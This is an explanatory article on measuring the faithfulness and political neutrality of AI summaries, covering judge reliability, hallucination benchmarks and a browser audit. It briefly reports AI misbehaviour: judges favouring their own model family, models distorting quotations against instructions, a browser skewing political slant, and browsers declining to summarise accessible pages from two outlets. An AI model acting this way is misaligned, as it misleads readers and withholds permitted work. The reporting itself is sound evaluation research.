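| London charges drivers to enter its centre. | Supported |
| London has done so since 2003. | Unverifiable |

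The article supports seven of the nine claims in the summary (78%), but three of the five sentences in that same summary (60%).

The claim count also depends on who splits the summary. Separating the petition's existence from its size would give eight supported claims out of ten, and leaving the London sentence whole would give six out of eight. A strict judge could also reject the eighth claim, because the article says that London charges drivers but doesn't say where. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports that how finely a text is split affects the results of checking, and that no way of splitting helps consistently across checking models.

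When a summary is split too coarsely, the typical error is that the checker accepts a claim with several parts on evidence for only some of them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) often found this error among the wrongly labelled claims it examined. The London sentence, if left whole, is prone to the same error because only half of it is in the article.

A judge may also accept a claim as supported because it matches the judge's training data, even when the claim is not in the article. The date London introduced its charge is one example. In *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested judges and found that true but unsupported additions were the main obstacle.

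Some researchers have the judge check claims against outside sources instead of the article, which tests factuality rather than faithfulness. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) ran four such claim-splitting methods on summaries written by people and by five 2026 models. All four methods ranked the human summaries above the models' on average, but no model came first on all four. On science news, the human summaries scored below the models' average when only the source counted as evidence, but their scores recovered when outside knowledge counted too. The instructions for those summaries had invited writers to explain technical terms, so a source-only check penalised them for doing so.

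### Sentences, claims and whole summaries

In the browser audit, Xia and colleagues counted sentences. Their judge, GPT-5.5, first rewrote each sentence so that it made sense on its own, then labelled it. It kept hedges and attributions, and did not split or merge sentences.

One faulty detail fails a whole sentence, so the sentence score depends on how the summary is split into sentences. If the Aldmouth summary joined its first two sentences into one ("voted 7 to 4 to charge drivers £6 a day to enter the town centre from 1 May"), the source would contradict the new sentence, and two of four sentences would be supported instead of three of five. The sentence score would fall from 60% to 50% with no change in content, while the claim score would stay at 78%. But easy facts such as "Dana Reeve is the mayor" raise the claim score, so a model that pads its summary with them will look more accurate.

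A third option is to pass a summary only if everything in it is supported. The Aldmouth summary fails, as do most of the browsers' summaries. Edge has a higher share of supported sentences than Comet (88.3% against 83.4%) but a lower share of fully supported summaries (25.3% against 42.1%). If every summary had ten sentences and the unsupported ones were spread at random, about 29% of Edge's summaries would be fully supported (0.883 to the power of ten), and about 16% of Comet's. Edge's actual figure is close to this, but Comet's is more than twice as high. Shorter summaries alone could explain this only if Comet's averaged about five sentences. A reader who relies on a whole summary is therefore safer with Comet, although a single quoted sentence is more likely to be supported if it comes from Edge.

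The strict rule can make checks of single sentences less accurate. *DecMetrics* (2025) split claims into smaller facts and accepted a claim only if the source supported every one. This was slightly less accurate than checking whole claims, probably because good claims failed on smaller facts that were unimportant and hard to verify.

### Checking the judge against people

A judge's labels are of little use until someone has compared them with human labels. For the browser audit, two people independently labelled 269 of the 880 sentences used to test GPT-5.5 and agreed on 87% of them. They resolved their disagreements, and one of them labelled the rest. In a separate check of 206 rewritten sentences, only two misrepresented the summary.

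GPT-5.5's 94% agreement with these labels is less impressive than it sounds, because the people had marked 717 of the 880 sentences as supported. A judge that answered "supported" every time would have agreed with them on 81%. Only 19 sentences were marked as contradicted, so a judge that missed all of them could still have reached 98%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. If p is the observed agreement and c the agreement to expect from two raters who hand out labels at random in their usual proportions, then

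κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The two people had a kappa of 0.67, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 61% of sentences. If GPT-5.5 used the three labels about as often as the people did, its kappa would be about 0.81. That is good, though it doesn't make the model a better reader than the people, since it was compared with labels they had already discussed and corrected.

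Xia and colleagues also report an F1 score of 0.91 for the judge. For each label, F1 combines the share of the judge's uses that were right with the share of true cases it found. For their political measures, they averaged F1 over the labels with equal weight. If they did the same here, the judge must have found most of the contradictions, because missing all 19 would have kept the average below 0.67. With only 19 contradictions, though, each one missed would lower the share found by about five percentage points.

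As summaries improve and errors become rarer, a larger share of the errors a judge flags will be false alarms. Suppose a judge catches 90% of faulty sentences and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. If 18.5% of sentences are faulty, as in the audit's sample, 87% of its flags are right and it agrees with people on 96% of sentences. If only 2% are faulty, the same judge agrees with people on 97% of sentences, but only 38% of its flags are right. Balanced accuracy would be about 93% in both cases, so only the share of correct flags shows the problem.

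A judge's verdict may also change for reasons unrelated to the summary, such as the order of the source articles. When Wan and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge summaries that each covered several news articles, its balanced accuracy on one collection rose from 52.2% with the articles in random order to 60.0% with the most relevant article first. They recommend checking the summary against each article separately, which does not depend on the order and was almost as accurate on average as giving the judge all the articles at once.

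### Whether judges favour their own family

Many judges come from the same companies as the models they assess, and several studies have looked for favouritism. A judge may score its own answers higher than others' because they really are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the scores a judge gives its own answers with reference judgments of their quality.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) instead compared how different judges treated the same answers in *Who Judges Matters*. They used four families of open models from 2024 (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). In each family, a smaller model answered general chatbot questions and a larger one judged pairs of answers, giving 9,312 verdicts in total. Each judge favored its own family's answers more often than the other three judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The simple comparison would have made Qwen look heavily biased and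 Yi almost fair, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

Familiar wording may explain much of this favouritism. The wording of answers from a judge's own model family was about twice as predictable to it as the wording of answers from other families, and allowing for predictability reduced the measured favouritism by 61%. The researchers do not treat this as proof of the cause. They also found that 55.4% of verdicts changed when they swapped the order of the two answers.

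Other results are mixed. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own output, but that Llama and Mistral models did not favour output from their own families. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, which is consistent with judges responding to an answer's style rather than the name on it.

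Using several judges is a better safeguard. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had their five models score one another's summaries and discarded each model's scores for its own. The models come from different developers, so this also removes any preference for models from the same family. Including the models' scores for their own summaries reversed some comparisons between human and model summaries.

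The browser audit relied on one judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Edge scored highest for accuracy. Microsoft has built Edge's Copilot assistant largely on OpenAI's models, so a bias towards those models could have widened Edge's lead. Bias probably doesn't explain the whole lead, because deciding whether an article supports a sentence is less subjective than choosing the better of two answers, and the judge's labels closely matched human labels overall. Comparing the two sets of labels separately for each browser would show whether the judge was more lenient with Edge.

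## The benchmarks and how models score on them

A benchmark is a fixed set of texts with a scoring rule, so that researchers can give many models the same test. Some summarisation benchmarks score summarisers, the models that write the summaries, while others score detectors, the automatic checks that look for errors in them. Most published scores for summarisers come from a detector, so they are only as reliable as that detector.

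### From old news collections to hard cases

Until about 2022, researchers mostly ranked summarisers by their ROUGE scores on two news collections, XSum and CNN/DailyMail. CNN/DailyMail pairs articles from the two outlets with their editors' bullet-point highlights. To test error detectors, researchers had people label the errors in summaries of articles from these collections. FRANK (2021) sorts the errors by type, and AggreFact (2023) combines several labelled sets. Both are dated because their summaries come from models older than ChatGPT.

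*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), published at a conference in April 2025, was built to provide human labels for summaries by newer models. Its passages come from older datasets for summarisation, fact-checking and entailment. A few are designed to mislead models by mixing facts about two unrelated people in the same profession. Ten models from eight families summarised each passage, and five automated detectors checked the summaries for errors. The researchers kept the passages where the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries, because software can already find the obvious errors.

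Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked every doubtful phrase in 660 summaries of 66 passages. A phrase was "unwanted" if the passage contradicted it, or if neither the passage nor general knowledge supported it. It was "benign" if the passage didn't support it but it was true or reasonable enough for a reader to accept. It was "questionable" if readers could disagree. Each summary took the worst label given to any of its phrases. In the Aldmouth summary, "1 May" would be unwanted, and "since 2003", which refers to London, would be benign.

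Even specialists found this hard, and they sometimes agreed no better than chance when working alone. After they discussed their differences, agreement corrected for chance reached 0.75 for the clear cases, but only 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category.

GPT-4o had the smallest share of summaries with unwanted content (39%), followed by GPT-3.5-Turbo (44%), while Command-R had the largest (74%). These rates apply only to passages chosen for their difficulty. With about 60 summaries per model, GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo is three summaries.

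The best of 12 detectors, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%, and most of the others were closer to 50%. The five detectors whose disagreements determined which cases were selected were likely to score low. But the three versions of MiniCheck, which weren't used in the selection, scored only 50% to 55%, so the cases seem to be hard in themselves. The benchmark's main limitation is the length of its passages. Half of them have between 106 and 380 words, which is short even for a news story.

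### Outside knowledge and double meanings

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, thought "benign" and "questionable" too vague for annotators to apply consistently. Their benchmark, VeriGray, reuses FaithBench's documents but defines the labels by logic. D stands for the document, E for knowledge about the world, and s for a sentence of the summary. D ⊨ s means that the document implies the sentence, ⊭ means "does not imply", and ¬s is the denial of s. The examples below are invented:

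| VeriGray label | Condition | Example from an Aldmouth summary |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | D ⊨ s | The charge is £6 a day. |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The charge starts on 1 May. |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but D and E together ⊨ s | London has charged drivers since 2003. |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s and D ⊭ ¬s, and D and E together ⊭ s | The charge will raise £2 million a year. |
| Ambiguous | Two readings of s get different labels | The council voted to charge drivers on Tuesday. |

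The last sentence is correct if Tuesday is the day of the vote, but not if it is the day drivers pay. VeriGray also has a label for sentences that state no fact, and it splits "supported" by whether the document states the point outright. The browser audit's single label "unverifiable" covers both Out-Dependent and Fabricated sentences.

One VeriGray case shows why annotators had trouble. A report said that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary said that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would call this supported, because the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket, but other readers would have to look that up, so the sentence is Out-Dependent.

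Two graduate students labelled 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries, including new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-8B. They had to cite a reliable web page for every Out-Dependent label. Five model judges then checked the other labels, except Ambiguous ones, and the students reviewed every disagreement. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, and on average about 8% of the models' sentences were Out-Dependent. Whether sentences that rely on outside knowledge count as errors can therefore affect a model's error rate more than its unfaithful sentences do. The label definitions assume that the document never contradicts the facts, which is a poor assumption for news.

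FHSumBench, which Qi and colleagues used to test judges, distinguishes true additions from false ones and scores only detectors. Earlier labelled sets, such as the one by Maynez and colleagues, contained too few true additions to be of much use for this.

Qi and colleagues took news summaries that people had marked as correct and inserted a description of a person or place from Wikidata, a public database of facts. In one summary, they described Belfast as "a city of the United Kingdom". In another version, they used a description of something else, which called Belfast a city in America. Of the resulting 1,336 summaries, about a third had a true addition, a third had a false one and a third were unchanged.

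Random guessing would give an F1 score of 0.32 on these three categories. GPT-4o scored 0.46, and 0.50 when it could look up evidence in the article and a knowledge base. Llama 3 8B scored 0.33 without that evidence, barely better than guessing. Newer judges may do much better. The benchmark is also artificial, because a stock description attached to a name is easier to spot than a fact that a model has worked into its own sentence. Wikidata has little on people who have just entered the news.

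### The two leaderboards

Scores for recent models come mostly from two leaderboards, which companies run and update. The figures below are from November and December 2025, and developers have since released stronger models.

Vectara sells software that detects and corrects hallucinations, and has ranked models on their summaries since 2023. Its original test used 1,000 short documents, mainly from CNN/DailyMail, according to SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara*. The leading models' scores eventually became too close to tell the models apart. In November 2025 Vectara replaced the documents with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects such as law, medicine, finance, politics and sport. About half are difficult texts such as technical manuals. Scores on the new test cannot be compared with scores on the old one.

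The prompt requires each model to use only the passage, infer nothing, keep the passage's tone, and write no more than 20% of its length. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The score does not measure whether the model kept the tone.

At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite hallucinated least often, in 3.3% of its summaries. Larger models that reason at length before answering did worse. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

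Vectara has no obvious business reason to favour one developer's model over another's. But it benefits if customers believe that hallucination is common and that HHEM can find it, and it recommends its own products at the end of its announcement of the new test. The announcement does not include a figure for how often HHEM agrees with people on the new articles, and outsiders cannot check because the articles are private. On FaithBench's hard cases, the commercial version of HHEM had a balanced accuracy of 56%.

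Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) is a broader test of whether a model keeps to a document. It has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. The documents average 2,500 tokens, or roughly 1,600 words (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). Hired raters wrote the requests. About 42% are for some kind of summary, and most of the others are for facts, explanations or comparisons.

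A response passes only if model judges find that the document supports every claim that needs support. It must also answer the request. "Wind energy is good because it is renewable and clean, but it has some challenges too" would fail as a summary of a detailed report, even though it is faithful to the source.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) kept the requests but changed the judges. It also added other tests, including a parametric knowledge test of 2,104 questions that the model must answer from memory. According to Google DeepMind (2025), Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, holds the private questions and runs the tests.

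| Model | Responses that keep to the document | Questions answered correctly from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56.1% | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.8% | 33.2% |
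| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1% | 15.8% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | 20.5% |

Most of these scores have a margin of error of about two points, so Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are effectively tied on faithfulness to the document. Models often rank differently on faithfulness and general knowledge, so a model's knowledge score is a poor guide to how well it will summarise an article. Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on knowledge but was no more faithful, and o3 scored well on knowledge but was second to last on faithfulness.

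### Why the same model ranks differently

GPT-5 was unfaithful in about 6% of its sentences on VeriGray and in more than 10% of its summaries on Vectara's leaderboard, and it failed on about 30% of requests in FACTS Grounding. Part of the difference comes from the unit of counting. VeriGray's summaries average five sentences. If 6% of sentences are faulty and the faults fall at random, about 27% of five-sentence summaries contain at least one faulty sentence (1 − 0.94⁵), which is close to the FACTS figure.

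Vectara found that longer articles generally led to more hallucinated summaries, whereas Xia and colleagues found slightly better accuracy for longer news articles in their browser audit. Both results can be right because the scoring differed. Vectara counts a whole summary as hallucinated if it contains unsupported content, and it lets summaries grow with the article, so a longer article gives a model more chances to make an error. Xia and colleagues scored individual sentences and controlled for summary length. Vectara's articles are also far more varied, and its longest are much longer than most news stories.

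Vectara's ranking fails a summary for a single unsupported claim, which favors short summaries. This may be one reason a small model leads the ranking while several of the most capable models do badly. FACTS Grounding applies the same rule, but its judges also reject answers that say too little. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro score near the top of that benchmark.

The benchmarks also treat refusals differently. Vectara leaves them out of its hallucination rate and reports them separately. If a model declines to summarise 50 of 1,000 articles and makes errors in 38 of the other 950, its hallucination rate is 4%, but it has failed to give a sound summary of 8.8% of the articles. Vectara limits this effect by including in its main chart only models that answered at least 95% of the time. FACTS Grounding instead counts an evasive answer as a failure.

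The choice of judge can move a score by more than ten points. Google's first version of FACTS Grounding used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues tested all five on 320 responses that people had labelled. People accepted 252 of the responses and rejected 68. The precision and recall that the researchers report for each judge, with the prompt from its own version, imply these counts:

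| Judge | Bad responses caught, of 68 | Good responses rejected, of 252 | Share of all responses accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) | 10 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-4o (old) | 20 | 29 | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 19 | 54 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 33 | 42 | 77% |
| GPT-5 (new) | 46 | 69 | 64% |

The correct score was 79%. The old judges together would have reported 86%, because they missed most of the bad responses. The new judges are better at finding errors, but they would report 70% because they also reject many good responses. When GPT-5 rejects a response, it is right only 40% of the time. The scores in the FACTS table are probably several points too low for many models, and useful mainly for comparing models.

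Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell by about as much as expected from these counts. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a self-reported 87.8% for a preview of the model under the old judges, and the released model scored 74.2% under the new ones. Anyone comparing a score from before December 2025 with a later one would see a steep decline, even though the model had not become less faithful.

The new judges may also give higher scores to models from their own developers. Both judges come from Google and OpenAI, which also made the top four models in the table. The change removed Anthropic's Claude as a judge. But OpenAI also made the bottom two models, so favouritism cannot explain the whole ranking. Google also has an interest in the result, because it designed the test and its model ranks first.

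True additions affect the ranking most clearly in FaithBench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fourth of ten when only unwanted content counted as an error, with errors in 49% of its summaries. When benign and questionable content also counted, its rate rose to 84% and it fell to joint seventh, while GPT-3.5-Turbo moved from second to first. Claude added more background that readers might welcome, so its rank depends on whether they do. Counting true additions as errors is easier to justify in Vectara and FACTS Grounding, because their prompts forbid outside knowledge and a model that adds it has disobeyed an instruction.

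### News, and the age of a test set

FACTS Grounding has no news category. Its documents cover medicine, law, technology, finance and retail products, so its scores apply to news only by analogy. CNN/DailyMail, XSum and the labelled datasets built on them consist entirely of news, and FHSumBench also uses news summaries. FaithBench and VeriGray include some news among other passages. Vectara's new test includes news articles, but the sample Vectara published as an easy text is an NBC News article giving advice on panic attacks, which doesn't depend on recent events.

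None of these benchmarks is guaranteed to use news from after a current model's knowledge cutoff. VeriGray's printed examples are about events in 2015, such as the downing of a Russian Su-24 jet. Vectara's articles date from November 2025 at the latest, so they may be in the training data of a model trained in 2026. Cheng and colleagues say that their tests do not cover fast-changing information. TempoSum, for summaries, and LiveNewsBench, for assistants that search, are meant to fill this gap.

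A public test becomes easier as it ages, partly because models may have read its articles during training. For CNN/DailyMail and XSum, they may have read the reference summaries too. Developers can also tune their models on the public questions. Half of the FACTS Grounding requests are private to protect against this tuning, but models may still have read the documents used in those requests.

Jacovi and colleagues concede that models may have trained on the FACTS documents but think the test is still sound. They argue that the requests are new, that pretraining does not reward a model for sticking to a document, and that all leading models have trained on much the same web text. This argument is persuasive for ranking models on familiar material but much weaker as evidence about breaking news. When a model has already trained on coverage of an event, a detail it fills in from memory will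 often be correct and may well be in the article too, so the judge has nothing to flag. The same habit could produce an error in a summary of an event the model has not seen covered, such as last night's council vote.

A correct label can also become wrong as a benchmark ages. VeriGray's article on Nicklaus says that five men have won all four of golf's major championships and that Rory McIlroy could join them. McIlroy did so in April 2025. A model that now writes "six" contradicts the article but is right about the world, a case that VeriGray's definitions assume will not arise.

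## How summarising changes the political slant and tone of an article

A summary can pass every test of faithfulness and still describe a politician or a policy more favourably or more harshly than its article did. Shortening an article means choosing which facts and quotations to keep, how to word them and what to put first, and each choice can favour a side. Some researchers measure neutrality by whether the summary keeps the article's tone and adds no slant, while others measure it by whether the summary removes the article's slant.

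### How condensing shifts the slant

The Aldmouth article mentions both a petition against the road charge and the mayor's plan to spend the money on buses. A headline-length summary has room for only one of them. "Council votes for £6 road charge despite petition" and "Council votes for £6 road charge to fund buses" are equally faithful to the article, but the first helps opponents of the charge and the second helps its supporters.

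A summary can't include every quotation, and how well it represents a speaker depends partly on where they appear in the source. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that summaries of European Parliament debates tended to represent speakers in the middle of a debate less closely than those at either end. Differences between parties became measurable only after the researchers corrected for speaking order. Models can also change a quoted person's position. In *Fair or Framed?*, seven models wrote news articles from collections of opinions, and in 33% to 38% of quotations they turned a supporter's statement into an opposing one, although the instructions forbade distortion. The rate is probably much lower for summaries, because summarising an article leaves less room for invention than writing one from opinions.

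Summaries often drop loaded words. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) used 400 news articles in which annotators had marked the morally charged words for events, about 24 per article. Three open models wrote ordinary summaries of up to 200 words for 60 of these articles, and on average the summaries kept only five or six of the marked words, counting repeated words once. In one article, campaign groups condemned a US climate plan in strong terms, but a typical summary might say only that they criticised it.

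The choice of verb can also change an article's slant. In the browser audit by Xia and colleagues, Comet summarised one article as arguing that it was misleading to blame Trump for something. Edge began its summary of the same article by saying that it discussed whether Trump was responsible, which presents the article's argument as an open question.

Some summaries are more emotionally charged than the original article. The summary of a subtle report in The Hill on a contested Democratic primary introduced words such as "flashpoint" and "conflict". Another article began by saying that a fire was under control and then explained how it had started. Its summaries followed chronological order and opened with the fire breaking out, so the judge found more fear in them although the facts were the same.

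Names may also influence the wording. Zhou and Tan, in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, swapped the names of Donald Trump and Joe Biden in articles and found that older summarisers gave Trump less emphasis. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, kept the article the same and changed only the outlet named in the prompt. For five open models, the share of people and organisations portrayed negatively differed by 12 to 16 percentage points on average between summaries with and without a named outlet. Part of this difference is probably chance, because the settings allowed some randomness and even two summaries from the same prompt would have differed.

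The audit's results show a similar pattern. Of the neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% left-leaning ones. Of those from left-leaning outlets, 6% received left-leaning summaries and almost none right-leaning ones. The browsers had access to the outlet's name, which may have influenced the summaries. The articles may also have had a slight slant that the judge detected only in the shorter text.

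### Two ways to score a change of tone

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, count any change of tone as a fault. They had four models summarise 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN, and used GPT-4o mini to label each interview and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. If t(xᵢ) is the tone of interview i and t(sᵢ) the tone of its summary, the score is the share of pairs whose labels differ:

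φ = (1/n) × Σ 1[t(xᵢ) ≠ t(sᵢ)]

The bracketed term is 1 when the labels differ and 0 when they match. The models are small or old by current standards. Alessa and colleagues also report the direction of each change, which gives these totals:

| Model | Tone changed | Towards neutral | Away from neutral | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 21.9% | 11.2% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.1% | 12.2% | 9.7% | 0.2% |
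| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 24.8% | 13.1% | 11.5% | 0.2% |
| Phi-3 mini | 26.2% | 15.5% | 9.9% | 0.8% |

Xia and colleagues instead count a move towards neutral as an improvement and a move away from it as a fault. More than half of the faults in this table would be improvements under their rule.

On average, the browsers turned 34.8% of negative articles into non-negative summaries and 8.8% of the other articles into negative ones. Since about half of the articles were negative, the label changed for roughly 22% of all articles. By the stricter rule, the browsers of 2026 would do no better than Llama 3 8B, though the comparison is loose because the audit used two labels instead of three. The browsers differed from the older models mainly in the direction of the changes, with about four in five towards neutral, compared with just over half for the older models.

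Alessa and colleagues also tested whether summaries favour the opening of an interview. They split each interview into thirds and converted each third, and the summary, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. They compared the embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. They counted a summary as biased towards the opening if its similarity to the first third exceeded its similarity to the middle third by more than 0.05. Between 4.0% and 6.1% of the news summaries met this test. Favouring the opening may be right for an ordinary news report, since reporters put the main news first, but it does more harm in an interview, where a guest's best answer to a criticism may come halfway through.

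### What three browsers did to political slant

For the audit, GPT-5.2 placed every article and summary on a five-point scale from far left to far right. It also labelled each text's stance towards Democrats, and towards Republicans, as positive, neutral or negative. The percentages below are the shares of slanted articles whose summaries were closer to neutral:

| Slant of the article | Articles | All browsers | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
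|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 28.3% | 34% | 30% | 21% |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 33.3% | 53% | 28% | 19% |
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 34.9% | 37% | 38% | 30% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 33.3% | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 41.2% | 53% | 40% | 31% |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 22.6% | 24% | 24% | 20% |

The browsers wrote neutral summaries of 94.7% of the 8,381 articles without an ideological slant. They removed slant much more often than they added it, but their summaries of about seven in ten slanted articles kept the slant.

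The gap between left and right comes entirely from Edge. Chrome and Comet toned down left-leaning articles slightly more often than right-leaning ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. The browsers were also more likely to tone down an article that went against its outlet's usual politics. Right-leaning articles received more neutral summaries 62% of the time in left-leaning outlets, compared with 42% in centrist outlets.

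Xia and colleagues had planned to include Breitbart, which is right-wing, and ZeroHedge in these results, but left them out because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages, even though the articles were accessible.

### Why praise of Republicans faded more often

All three browsers toned down praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them. Xia and colleagues read 20 articles and their 60 summaries and suggest two reasons. First, articles tend to convey praise through framing, emphasis and one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses, whereas hostility often takes the form of substantive criticism that is the main content of the story. Second, articles hostile to Republicans tend to be about the criticism throughout, while criticism of Democrats is often a side theme in an article that favours Republicans. Of the anti-Democratic articles, 27% were also pro-Republican,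 but only 14% of the anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

The browsers toned down praise and criticism of Democrats about equally often, so praise being easier to lose than criticism doesn't explain the gap for Republicans on its own. The side themes could explain why Democrats show no such gap, by making criticism of them easy to lose as well. If both explanations hold, praise of either party should be toned down at a similar rate. That fits Chrome (40% for Republicans and 38% for Democrats) and Comet (31% and 30%), but not Edge (53% and 37%).

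The overlap between praising one party and attacking the other is probably too small to explain the whole gap. If the browsers toned down anti-Democratic articles that didn't praise Republicans as often as anti-Republican ones, the rate would be 22.6%. They would then have had to tone down 62% of the anti-Democratic articles that did praise Republicans to reach the overall 33.3%. Differences in subject don't explain the gap either. Xia and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for topic, article length and the outlet's leaning. Its estimates imply that the odds of a toned-down summary were still 3.7 times as high for pro-Republican articles as for anti-Republican ones in Chrome, 2.5 times in Comet and about 10 times in Edge.

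Labelling errors may have widened the gap. Only 6% of the articles were pro-Republican, so if the judge wrongly gave that label to even a few of the many neutral articles, the mistakes would make up a sizeable part of the group. Most of their summaries would then get the correct neutral label and look toned down. Similar mistakes on the summaries would create pro-Republican labels that the articles never had. Comparing the total number of articles and summaries with each label largely cancels these errors. The audit's counts give the following changes from articles to summaries:

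| Label | Edge | Chrome | Comet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | −25% | −21% | −9% |
| Right-leaning | −48% | −14% | 0% |
| Pro-Democratic | −16% | −17% | −5% |
| Anti-Democratic | −33% | −25% | −22% |
| Pro-Republican | −44% | −22% | −14% |
| Anti-Republican | −20% | −19% | −15% |

On this count, Chrome and Comet reduced praise and criticism of Republicans by similar amounts. All three browsers still reduced criticism of Democrats more than criticism of Republicans, as the side-theme explanation predicts. But Chrome and Comet also reduced left-leaning slant more than right-leaning slant, so they did not consistently favour one side.

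Edge is different because its gap remains however it is measured. Articles hostile to Republicans outnumbered favourable ones by about five to one, and among Edge's summaries the ratio was about seven to one. Someone who read many of these summaries would see a less favourable picture of Republicans than the articles gave, even though each toned-down summary looks more neutral than its article. Edge's opening line described the summary as "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles but only 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may be biased towards toning down pro-Republican content. They could not see Edge's instructions or its model, so the cause is unknown.

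### Anger, fear and style

The browsers removed anger far more often than fear:

| Feeling | Articles that expressed it | Toned down in the summary | Added where the article had none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negativity | 49% | 34.8% | 8.8% |
| Anger | 60% | 56.1% | 2.3% |
| Fear | 78% | 21.2% | 11.7% |

Edge again changed the most, toning down 73% of angry articles, compared with 53% for Chrome and 42% for Comet. Comet toned down 17% of fearful articles and added fear to 14% of the others. These rates were close, but fearful articles were much more common, so Comet toned fear down about four times as often as it added it.

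Anger probably depends more on wording than fear does. A columnist's anger disappears when a model restates the column flatly, but a missile strike is frightening however it is described, and a short account may mention the threat sooner. Xia and colleagues examined 70 articles whose summaries were more fearful than the original in all three browsers, and 159 whose summaries were more negative. This usually happened because the summaries dropped hedges and context, as with the DOGE dividend checks. The browsers had not invented anything in these cases, so a check for made-up facts would not have caught the change.

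The summaries improved on most measures of style. They were clearer than the original for 80.3% of the articles that were hard to follow, and more impersonal for 72.7% of those with a personal tone. The browsers removed clickbait from 86.6% of the articles that had it, though only about 2% of all articles did. The summaries were also duller, and 78.0% of the 2,305 most engaging articles lost some of their appeal.

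### Drift towards the centre

*Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, January 2026) had nine models summarise 1,000 articles from a collection labelled left, centre or right, based on ratings by the media-rating site AllSides. Each model wrote four summaries of about 100 tokens per article: one faithful to the article, one centrist, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled all the summaries.

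The faithful summaries received the same label as their article only 38% to 44% of the time, and Gemini labelled most of the mismatched summaries as centre. Much of this apparent political flattening may come from the judge. When Gemini labelled original articles from the same collection, it agreed with the AllSides-based labels only about 47% of the time and also chose "centre" too often. The best summarisers were within a few points of that figure, so they may have kept most of the slant that Gemini could detect. Park and Kim also point out that the AllSides-based labels reflect the outlet, so a neutral report in a left-leaning newspaper counts as left.

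The summaries with a requested slant are better evidence. Gemini recognised 95% of the left-leaning summaries by Grok 4 and 89% of those by GPT-5, so it can detect a strong slant. It recognised fewer of the right-leaning ones, 83% for Grok 4 and 61% for GPT-5. For the four smaller open models, the figures were only 7% to 17%. Gemini nearly always rated the summaries it missed as centre rather than as the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that safety training makes models cautious about partisan language, but they did not test this. If Gemini is worse at recognising right-leaning text, that would produce some of the same results.

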